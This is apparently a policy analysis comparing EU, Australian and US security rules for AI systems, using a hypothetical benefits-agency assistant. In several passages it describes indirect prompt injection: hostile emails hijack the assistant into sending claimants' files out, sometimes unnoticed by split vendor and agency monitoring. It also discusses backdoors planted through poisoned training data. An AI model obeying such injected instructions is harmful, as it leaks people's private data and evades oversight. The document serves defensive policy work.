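These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them six days before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement (National Law Review, 2026), and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Leaseurope, 2026).

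Public bodies may have much longer to comply. The Act applies to a high-risk system already in service before the start date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An assistant that goes live in November 2027 could therefore run without complying for 32 months after the duties begin for new systems. Changing the model might count as a significant design change and end that grace period early. If so, an agency would have a reason to keep its old model even if a new one resisted attacks better.

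The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards were late. The Act's requirements are broad, and a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet them. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing one, prEN 18282, for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It was still a draft when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the EU does not appear to have approved a finished version since.

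ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European standard, but no EU law yet relies on it. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists no related directive or regulation in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Following the standard would be sensible preparation for Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but it would not give an agency any legal protection. Meanwhile, some member states are issuing their own advice. Ireland's national cyber security centre wrote *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) as the security companion to the country's guidelines on responsible AI in public services.

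No regulator can yet have enforced Article 15 against a public body, because the article does not apply.

### Two wider EU security laws

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but makers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). The first warning is due within 24 hours. A company that sells model-serving software or a connector would have to report an attack on it, which helps because vulnerability reports mostly come from researchers. The act probably doesn't cover an assistant that an agency builds only for itself, or free software from a hobbyist. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, complying with this act can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the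 AI Act.

NIS2, a 2022 directive, covers organisations including central government bodies and cloud providers. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, and several were late. The directive requires risk management, supply-chain security, access control, staff training and incident reports, with a first warning again due within 24 hours. It excludes bodies that work mainly in defence, national security or law enforcement. NIS2 would be the benefits agency's main source of duties on servers and staff accounts, and those duties are the same as for a payroll system.

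### Australia's security manual

The Australian Signals Directorate revises its Information Security Manual every three months. It added many of the manual's AI controls in December 2025 and has extended them since. The government's protective security framework requires most federal departments and agencies to apply the manual, and a senior official in each decides whether to accept a system's remaining risk, much as under an American ATO. Most of the controls below are in the directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), from the September edition, and ISM-2074 comes from the directorate's *December 2025 changes* (2025).

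| Part | Control | What it would do for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ISM-2085, hide exact confidence scores; ISM-2090, limit the rate of queries | Make it harder to refine an attack or copy the model |
| Training pipeline | ISM-2086 and ISM-2087, verify the source and integrity of models and training data; ISM-2072, store models in a format that can't run code | Catch altered case emails and malicious model files |
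| Inference infrastructure | ISM-2091, enforce resource limits | Stop requests that use up the chips |
| API integration | ISM-2156, give agents only the tools and permissions they need | Limit what a hijacked assistant can do |
| Human access | ISM-2093, restrict sensitive data by role; ISM-2074, keep a policy on general-purpose AI | Restrict what each caseworker can reach through the assistant, and set rules for outside chatbots |

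The model, the training pipeline and the API connections get the most specific controls. The controls for servers and staff accounts are mostly in the rest of the manual, which covers both in detail.

ISM-2085 would hide the scores that guided the laboratory attacks on published classifiers, but an attacker with his own copy of the classifier could still see them. ISM-2087 is easy to apply to the contractor's few thousand emails but nearly impossible to apply to the web text used to train a commercial model.

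The manual is more open than Article 15 or the British code about the limits of defences against indirect prompt injection. It warns that checking and marking outside text reduces the risk but "cannot be relied upon to make retrieved content trustworthy". It therefore says developers should stop such text from overriding instructions, permissions or requirements for human approval. Ordinary code can protect the permissions and approvals, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model won't follow a hostile instruction, so the advice on protecting instructions is more an aim than a control.

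ISM-2123 requires developers to securely delete prompts and outputs when a chat session is removed. This protects claimants' letters, but it could hinder investigators, because an attacker or careless employee who can delete a session may also delete the evidence of an injection. To protect the letters and keep the evidence, an agency would need separate, protected logs of security events.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *March 2026 changes* (2026) added a principle that makes an organisation's board or executive committee accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* (2026), the June edition of the directorate's manual treats AI as a software developer and a tool for defenders, as well as a system to protect.

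### Assessors and the policy on responsible use

Independent assessors approved by the directorate check systems through the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). They report on how well a system meets the manual but don't certify the system. Cybernion (2026), a consultancy, warns that assessors will now test a system against the AI controls if it runs an AI feature and holds information marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or higher.

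Cloud providers that serve government need an assessment at least every 24 months, and eight new editions of the manual come out in that time. A provider assessed in September 2025 might not be checked against the December 2025 controls until September 2027. An Australian benefits agency should therefore ask which edition the assessor used. IRAP reports are not normally public, so outsiders can't tell how AI products performed in the assessments.

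The Australian government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, from the Digital Transformation Agency, covers management more than security. Agencies must name officials who are accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it. The second version, in force since December 2025, is phasing in a register of AI uses and an assessment of their impact. The policy doesn't apply to the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies. It sets no technical requirements for any of the five parts, but assessors could at least use the register to see what to examine.

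The Australian National Audit Office published an audit of the Australian Taxation Office in February 2025. This audit is the closest thing to a test of these arrangements. The auditors found the tax office's governance of AI only partly effective, and 74% of its AI models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment. The tax office agreed to all the recommendations. The audit predates the manual's December 2025 controls and didn't measure resistance to attack.

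No published audit seems to have checked an Australian agency against the new controls. The Medicare statistics portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June 2026 was an ordinary website, so the relevant controls were the manual's older ones on validating input, authenticating users and logging.

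## Where the standards overlap, conflict and leave gaps

The benefits agency's vendor could easily end up describing the same login checks to FedRAMP, an Australian assessor, a British customer and the agency's own security team. Governments reduce this repetition by letting evidence gathered under one standard count towards another, but this can also hide weaknesses.

### How work under one text counts under another

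A mapping is a table that lists, for each item in one catalogue, the related items in another. A vendor that meets AC-6, the least-privilege control in SP 800-53, could use a mapping to find that Australia's ISM-2156 is similar, and reuse its AC-6 evidence. But related items aren't always equivalent. The vendor may have met AC-6 by reducing the permissions of staff accounts, while ISM-2156 is about the tools and permissions of AI agents. A mapping might also pair AU-6 with the logging rules in ETSI's standard, although AU-6 requires staff to review the logs and ETSI only recommends it.

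Two texts can also use the same term differently. *ENISA identifies gaps in approaches to the cybersecurity of AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) summarizes a report in which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, identified a narrow and a broad meaning of AI cybersecurity. The narrow meaning covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the AI's components, data and processes, and the broad one adds qualities such as accuracy and transparency. If a mapping between standards ignores this difference, a vendor could answer a question about resistance to attack with evidence that its model is accurate.

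A customer can inherit security controls from its supplier. The assistant inherits the data centre's guards and locks from the cloud provider, which supplies them for every system there. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), describes controls on AI services as typically "hybrid", meaning that the supplier carries out part of each control and the customer carries out the rest. The two have to agree exactly who does what.

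Splitting a control between the vendor and the agency can leave a gap even when both do their part. For SI-4 (system monitoring), the vendor watches its servers for intruders and the agency watches its own cloud account. If someone sends the assistant a slightly different hostile email every hour, the vendor processes the text but may not know who sent it, while the agency knows the sender but may not be looking at the text. The attack could go unnoticed even though both can truthfully report that they monitor their systems.

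Under reciprocity, one authorising body accepts another's assessment. US law tells agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate. In a May 2026 preview of its vulnerability rules, FedRAMP therefore told agencies not to ask providers for extra vulnerability information unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. An agency that does ask must notify FedRAMP. The restriction saves vendors from answering many slightly different questionnaires, but it also slows down an official who wants to ask about a possible problem. FedRAMP now calls its own decision a certification instead of an authorisation, which should help remind agencies that they still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

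The EU's presumption of conformity works differently because it concerns compliance with the law itself. Once Article 15 of the AI Act has its harmonised standard, providers that follow the standard will be presumed to comply with the article, and a regulator who disagrees will have to show why. That will considerably reduce providers' legal uncertainty. However, the Act lets providers of most listed high-risk systems, including those for public benefits, assess their own compliance. An EU benefits agency that commissioned its own assistant could therefore specify the system, assess it against the standard and sign the declaration that it complies.

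### Three attempts to measure overlap and gaps

Kressel and colleagues built SAFE-AI from the threats in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. They divided a system into four elements: the environment (servers and networks), the platform (software), the model and the data. For each threat, they listed the relevant SP 800-53 controls under each element, explained the concern and described the risk that would remain. They flagged 100 controls as potentially affected by AI, out of roughly a thousand in SP 800-53, counting optional enhancements.

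SAFE-AI includes interview questions for assessors. It changes only three of the seven steps in the US approval process (preparing, selecting controls and assessing them), so assessment teams can keep most of their existing routine.

SAFE-AI lists 15 controls for the disclosure of sensitive information but only one for model poisoning, SR-3 on supply chain processes. Yet its description of model poisoning also recommends controlling access and testing continually. An assessor who counted controls would overestimate the agency's protection against leaks, because most of the 15 restrict who can reach the data, and a hijacked assistant already has permission to reach it. Kressel and colleagues accept that agencies will need continuous monitoring to deal with the remaining risk.

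A mapping can also go out of date. The attack on the benefits assistant described earlier used four ATLAS techniques, from discovering the assistant's tools to emailing out the stolen passages. SAFE-AI reproduces the April 2025 version of ATLAS, which includes only one of the four, prompt injection. An assessor who relied on that version today would have a threat list that omits the step that is easiest to block.

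The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to measure overlap on a larger scale. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes how CSET researchers extracted more than 7,741 recommendations from 52 AI guidance documents and merged them into 258 under 34 topics. The documents came from governments, standards bodies, companies and universities, and covered safety, privacy and governance as well as security.

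On average, 30 recommendations became one. Merging removes detail as well as repetition. For instance, "restrict who can copy the weights" and "restrict which tools an agent can use" could both become "control access", but the benefits agency needs both of the original measures. Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that such guidance stays general, and they advise organisations to look for advice specific to their own use. Their second stage links the recommendations to more than 1,200 sources on how to carry them out. The merged list can help the agency find topics it has forgotten, but it is too general to write into a contract.

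In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan and colleagues looked for faults in three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and the EU's ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each one line by line and flagged any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. Their agreement was high (between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Four industry experts then checked a selection of the concerns, mainly the most serious, and a concern stayed on the list only if at least three of them agreed.

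Of the 136 concerns counted, 78 were in the NIST framework. The largest group of these, 32, came from processes the framework leaves undefined. Another 20 came from vague terms such as "acceptable limits", which two organisations could interpret very differently.

The study's best-known claim is that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks "unaddressed". The formula behind it is

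gap percentage = 100 × (concerns rated high or extremely high) / (all concerns)

This measures how serious the listed concerns are. It doesn't measure how many risks a framework deals with, and adding ten trivial concerns to the list would reduce the gap without making anyone safer. The published numbers also don't fit together:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Gap by the formula | Gap reported |
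|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23%, and 56.41% in a later passage |
| EU's ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75% |
| UK data protection toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80% |

The counts come from the detailed discussion of each framework, since a summary table swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. Different cut-offs for a "high" rating may explain the rest of the discrepancy. The three frameworks hardly differ by the formula, so the study gives little reason to think one is much worse than another. The individual examples are more useful than the percentages.

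A more basic objection is that a governance framework isn't a list of controls. NIST's framework tells an organisation how to manage AI risk, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the framework's expectations as "intentionally outcome-oriented", so that each organisation can choose its own evidence and controls. Madhavan and colleagues concede that the UK and EU documents had other purposes, but say that many organisations rely on such frameworks for security anyway.

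For a US agency the objection is mostly right. FISMA already requires the agency to use SP 800-53, and the study audited each framework as though an organisation used nothing else. But using both documents doesn't fill the gap that matters most to the benefits agency, because the framework and the catalogue both leave the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists three questions for a security standard: which components need protection, which threats they face, and how much protection is adequate in context. SAFE-AI covers the first two fairly well, but none of the texts settles how much protection is adequate for a language model that reads mail from strangers.

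### The benefits assistant under each set of rules

In the United States, FedRAMP assesses the vendor's service, GSA's clause may bind the contractor, and the agency's official authorises the assistant itself. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 also applies if the assistant counts as high-impact. A British agency would rely mostly on the security schedule in its contract, an EU agency on NIS2 until Article 15 takes effect, and an Australian one on the Information Security Manual and an assessor's report about the cloud provider.

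| Part | Texts that apply | Who is responsible | Evidence required | What no text makes anyone check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GSA's clause and M-25-21; Article 15; the Australian manual | The vendor, and the agency for its own tests | Notice of weaker guardrails; test results | Whether attackers who adapt succeed more often than the agency can tolerate |
| Training pipeline | SP 800-53 supply chain controls; ETSI's standard; Article 15 | The vendor for pre-training, the contractor for fine-tuning | Records of sources, and hashes | Whether the web text behind the commercial model planted a backdoor |
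| Inference infrastructure | FedRAMP's rules; NIS2 | The cloud provider and the vendor | Security indicators and monthly reports on flaws | Whether the provider's private serving software has flaws that its own staff missed |
| API integration | SP 800-53 access controls; the Australian manual; Article 15 in general terms | The agency and the contractor | The agency's own control assessment | Whether a permitted action began with an outsider's instruction |
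| Human access | SP 800-53 personnel and audit controls; M-25-21; NIS2 | Each employer for its own staff | Screening, training and log reviews | How often caseworkers catch a wrong draft |

The rules are strictest for servers, because assessors can check a version number against a list. For API connections, the agency writes the requirements, builds the system with its contractor and judges the result. A good inspector general might examine the system, but no rule requires it.

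Better rules can't close every gap. Nobody knows how to prove that a commercial model has no backdoor, so a requirement to check would produce only paperwork. But for the gaps in the last two rows, a regulator could reasonably require the agency to record which text led to each action and to put deliberately wrong drafts in the caseworkers' queue.

### When the provider replaces the model

Suppose the assistant goes live in January 2028. On Monday 6 March the vendor replaces the model with a newer one behind the same interface. The new model does better on general tests, but nobody has tried it on the agency's collection of hostile emails.

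Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the vendor decides what type of change this is.

| Type of change | What the provider owes its agency customers | Example in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No formal notice | Normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle |
| Adaptive | Notice within 10 business days after finishing | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
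| Transformative | Notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards | A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, such as training on it |
| Class change | A new assessment | None needed |

The examples include adding a model but not replacing one. Replacement probably counts as adaptive, in which case the agency's notice is due by 20 March. If the assistant receives a hundred hostile emails a day, 1,400 will have reached the new model by then.

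However, a change is transformative if it alters the service's risk profile. A new model that follows hidden instructions twice as often would alter it, but the vendor would have to test the model to find out. A vendor that doesn't test could therefore choose the shorter route in good faith. The rules do require the vendor to record how it classified the change and to include an analysis of the business or security impact in the notice. An agency should check whether that analysis mentions prompt injection.

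The agency's own authorization doesn't fill the gap automatically. CM-4, the control on impact analysis, requires an agency to examine the security effects of a change before making it. But the model service is outside the assistant's authorization boundary, and the agency hasn't changed anything. According to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2025), authorizing officials should already have allowed for the risk that providers will change their services. An official could do that by adding conditions to the ATO, such as requiring the assistant to call only a named version of the model and limiting it to drafting replies if the vendor withdraws that version.

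M-25-21's impact assessments continue throughout deployment and cover the model's performance, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The sensible reading is that a new model needs a new test, but an agency in a hurry could argue that it did the required testing before January and that changing the model is only maintenance. Agencies document their own compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency that decides it doesn't need a retest doesn't need a waiver either, so the public wouldn't learn of the decision.

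The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Here the agency is probably the provider. If the new model resists attacks less well, the change may affect compliance with Article 15, and only a test would reveal that. But if the agency's original assessment had said that the model would change from time to time and listed the tests each version must pass, the replacement would be a planned change.

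The planned change is the best of these approaches to copy, because it requires the agency to choose the tests before it has a new model that it is eager to use. Nothing stops a US agency from putting the same list in its ATO. The list would need regular updating, since new attacks soon make a fixed set of hostile emails outdated, as they do public benchmarks.

GSA's clause would add a notice by 13 March, but only if the contractor knew that the change had materially weakened the guardrails.

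FedRAMP has a good reason not to make agencies approve every change. It called its older approval process a "devastating bottleneck" that slowed the adoption of new technology. Delay can also harm security, because an agency waiting for approval could be keeping a weaker model in use, as the replayed attacks on two versions of Gemini suggest. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) adds that notification still requires strict change management. An agency that can stay on its old version during a short test gets most of the benefit of both approval and notification.

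### Where one rule makes another harder to follow

CISA's patching directive gives agencies three days to fix the worst flaws. That deadline is mostly compatible with retesting an assistant after a patch, though an agency may want more time. If the benefits agency runs its own fallback model, a patch to the serving software could break something, but running 1,000 stored hostile emails through the model at ten seconds each takes less than three hours. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks need much longer. A patch to the Container Toolkit should barely affect the model's replies, so the agency can install it first and bring in the testers later.

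A provider can also gain time by blocking the route to the flaw, and FedRAMP accepts that a full fix may then be unnecessary. If no patch exists yet, blocking the route may be the only choice. Less serious cases allow more time. Most flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities get 14 days, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*.

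Patches that change the model's behavior are harder to handle. FedRAMP treats security signature updates and ordinary code fixes as routine and requires no formal notice of them. A vendor would probably classify a change to its prompt injection filter the same way. If the vendor tightened the filter, the agency might not learn of the change until genuine letters from claimants started to disappear. GSA's requirement that contractors report changes that weaken performance might cover this case, if the contractor noticed the decline.

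Logging puts security and privacy in more direct conflict. Investigators want the full text of the model's inputs and outputs, but European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and the Australian manual has its rule on deleting chat sessions. Other rules set minimum retention periods, such as the AI Act's six months for automatic logs. US agencies can't destroy federal records without a schedule approved by the National Archives.

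The agency can avoid much of this conflict by not making another copy. The claimant's email is already in the mailbox, the rules are in the document store and the reply is in the sent folder. A security log could record which documents and versions the model read, which tools it used and who made the request, and investigators could rebuild the prompt from the originals. The agency would have to keep those originals long enough to investigate an intrusion discovered late. Services Australia didn't learn about the intrusion on its Medicare statistics portal for 83 days, so a 30-day limit would have destroyed the evidence, but a six-month limit would not.

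Fine-tuning extends the privacy problem to the model. Kressel and colleagues argue that a model that has changed after exposure to sensitive data is itself sensitive. The contractor therefore shouldn't test the fine-tuned assistant on a development machine that is less protected than the case records. This makes retesting slower and more expensive, even though the patching rules call for speed.

Provenance controls conflict with trade secrets. SAFE-AI lists SR-4, the provenance control, among the controls for models from outside suppliers. It also describes commercial training sets as huge and "ill-defined", and says vendors don't characterise their content well. An agency can't meet SR-4 in full without knowing a model's training sources, but a vendor that publishes them helps its competitors, may invite copyright claims and shows attackers which websites to poison. A trusted outside examiner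 could inspect the vendor's records in confidence and report only the result, though no such examination could find every poisoned document.

Incident rules disagree about how quickly a company or agency should report and about when the time limit starts.

| Rule | What starts the time limit | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, Class D, ratings N3 to N5 | The provider finishes evaluating the incident | 15 minutes |
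| FedRAMP, Class C, ratings N3 to N5 | The provider finishes evaluating the incident | 1 hour |
| NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | The organisation becomes aware | 24 hours |
| GSA's clause | The contractor discovers the incident | 72 hours |
| EU data protection law | The organisation becomes aware | 72 hours |
| AI Act, for most serious incidents | The provider or deployer becomes aware | 15 days |

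The shortest deadlines are less strict than they look because FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* requires the provider to evaluate an incident "promptly" but sets no limit in hours. A provider that took two days to decide what had happened could still report on time. It can't gain time by skipping the impact estimate, though, because it would then have to use the deadlines for N5. Earlier in the year, FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) gave providers one hour from identifying an incident to report certain attacks to CISA, whether confirmed or only suspected. The new approach should produce fewer false alarms but later warnings.

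The rules also differ on which incidents vendors must report. FedRAMP now focuses on threats to the confidentiality or integrity of federal data, and leaves outages to public status pages and similar notices. If an attacker took the model service down on the day payments went out, the vendor would not have to send federal customers a special report. A cloud provider in the EU would probably have to report a serious outage under NIS2.

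The vendor's deadlines may not apply to the attack that most worries the benefits agency. If a hostile email makes the assistant send out someone's file, the vendor's service has worked normally, so its staff have no incident to evaluate and only the agency could notice the leak.

### Shared assessments and independent checks

Companies that sell to several governments have the clearest reason to want one set of rules, but agencies have a reason too. Crichton and colleagues describe organisations with more guidance than they can read, some of it contradictory. A slow approval process may be one reason the Department of Agriculture put so many AI uses into service without an ATO, so reducing duplication might lead to more checks overall.

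Sharing an assessment can save agencies a lot of work. Suppose that a full assessment of a model service takes 400 hours and that 50 agencies want to use the service. Separate assessments would take 20,000 hours. One shared assessment, plus 40 hours for each agency to read it and examine its own part, would take 2,400 hours.

The case for repeating an assessment depends on what the first assessor misses. If each assessor has a 40% chance of missing a particular flaw and they work independently, then

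P(all n assessors miss it) = 0.4^n

If each assessor has a 40% chance of missing a flaw, three assessors working independently would all miss it 6.4% of the time. With one shared assessment, the chance stays at 40%, and a missed flaw would affect all fifty agencies.

The arithmetic makes that argument look stronger than it is, because assessors who read the same documents with the same checklist tend to miss the same things. Fifty assessors could have confirmed that a provider kept its customers in separate containers, and none would have found the flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit that let researchers break out of a container. CAISI's testers also found much more in their hijacking tests once they wrote new attacks instead of repeating old ones.

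Regulators should share material where differences add nothing, such as definitions, incident forms and evidence about data centres. They should be more careful about merging requirements, because a text that several governments can accept may contain the weaker version of each rule. A combined rule on logs, for example, might advise staff to read them rather than require it.

In the invented example, each agency would save about 350 hours. The benefits agency could spend 100 of them having testers who know its defences try to make the assistant email out a planted claimant's file.
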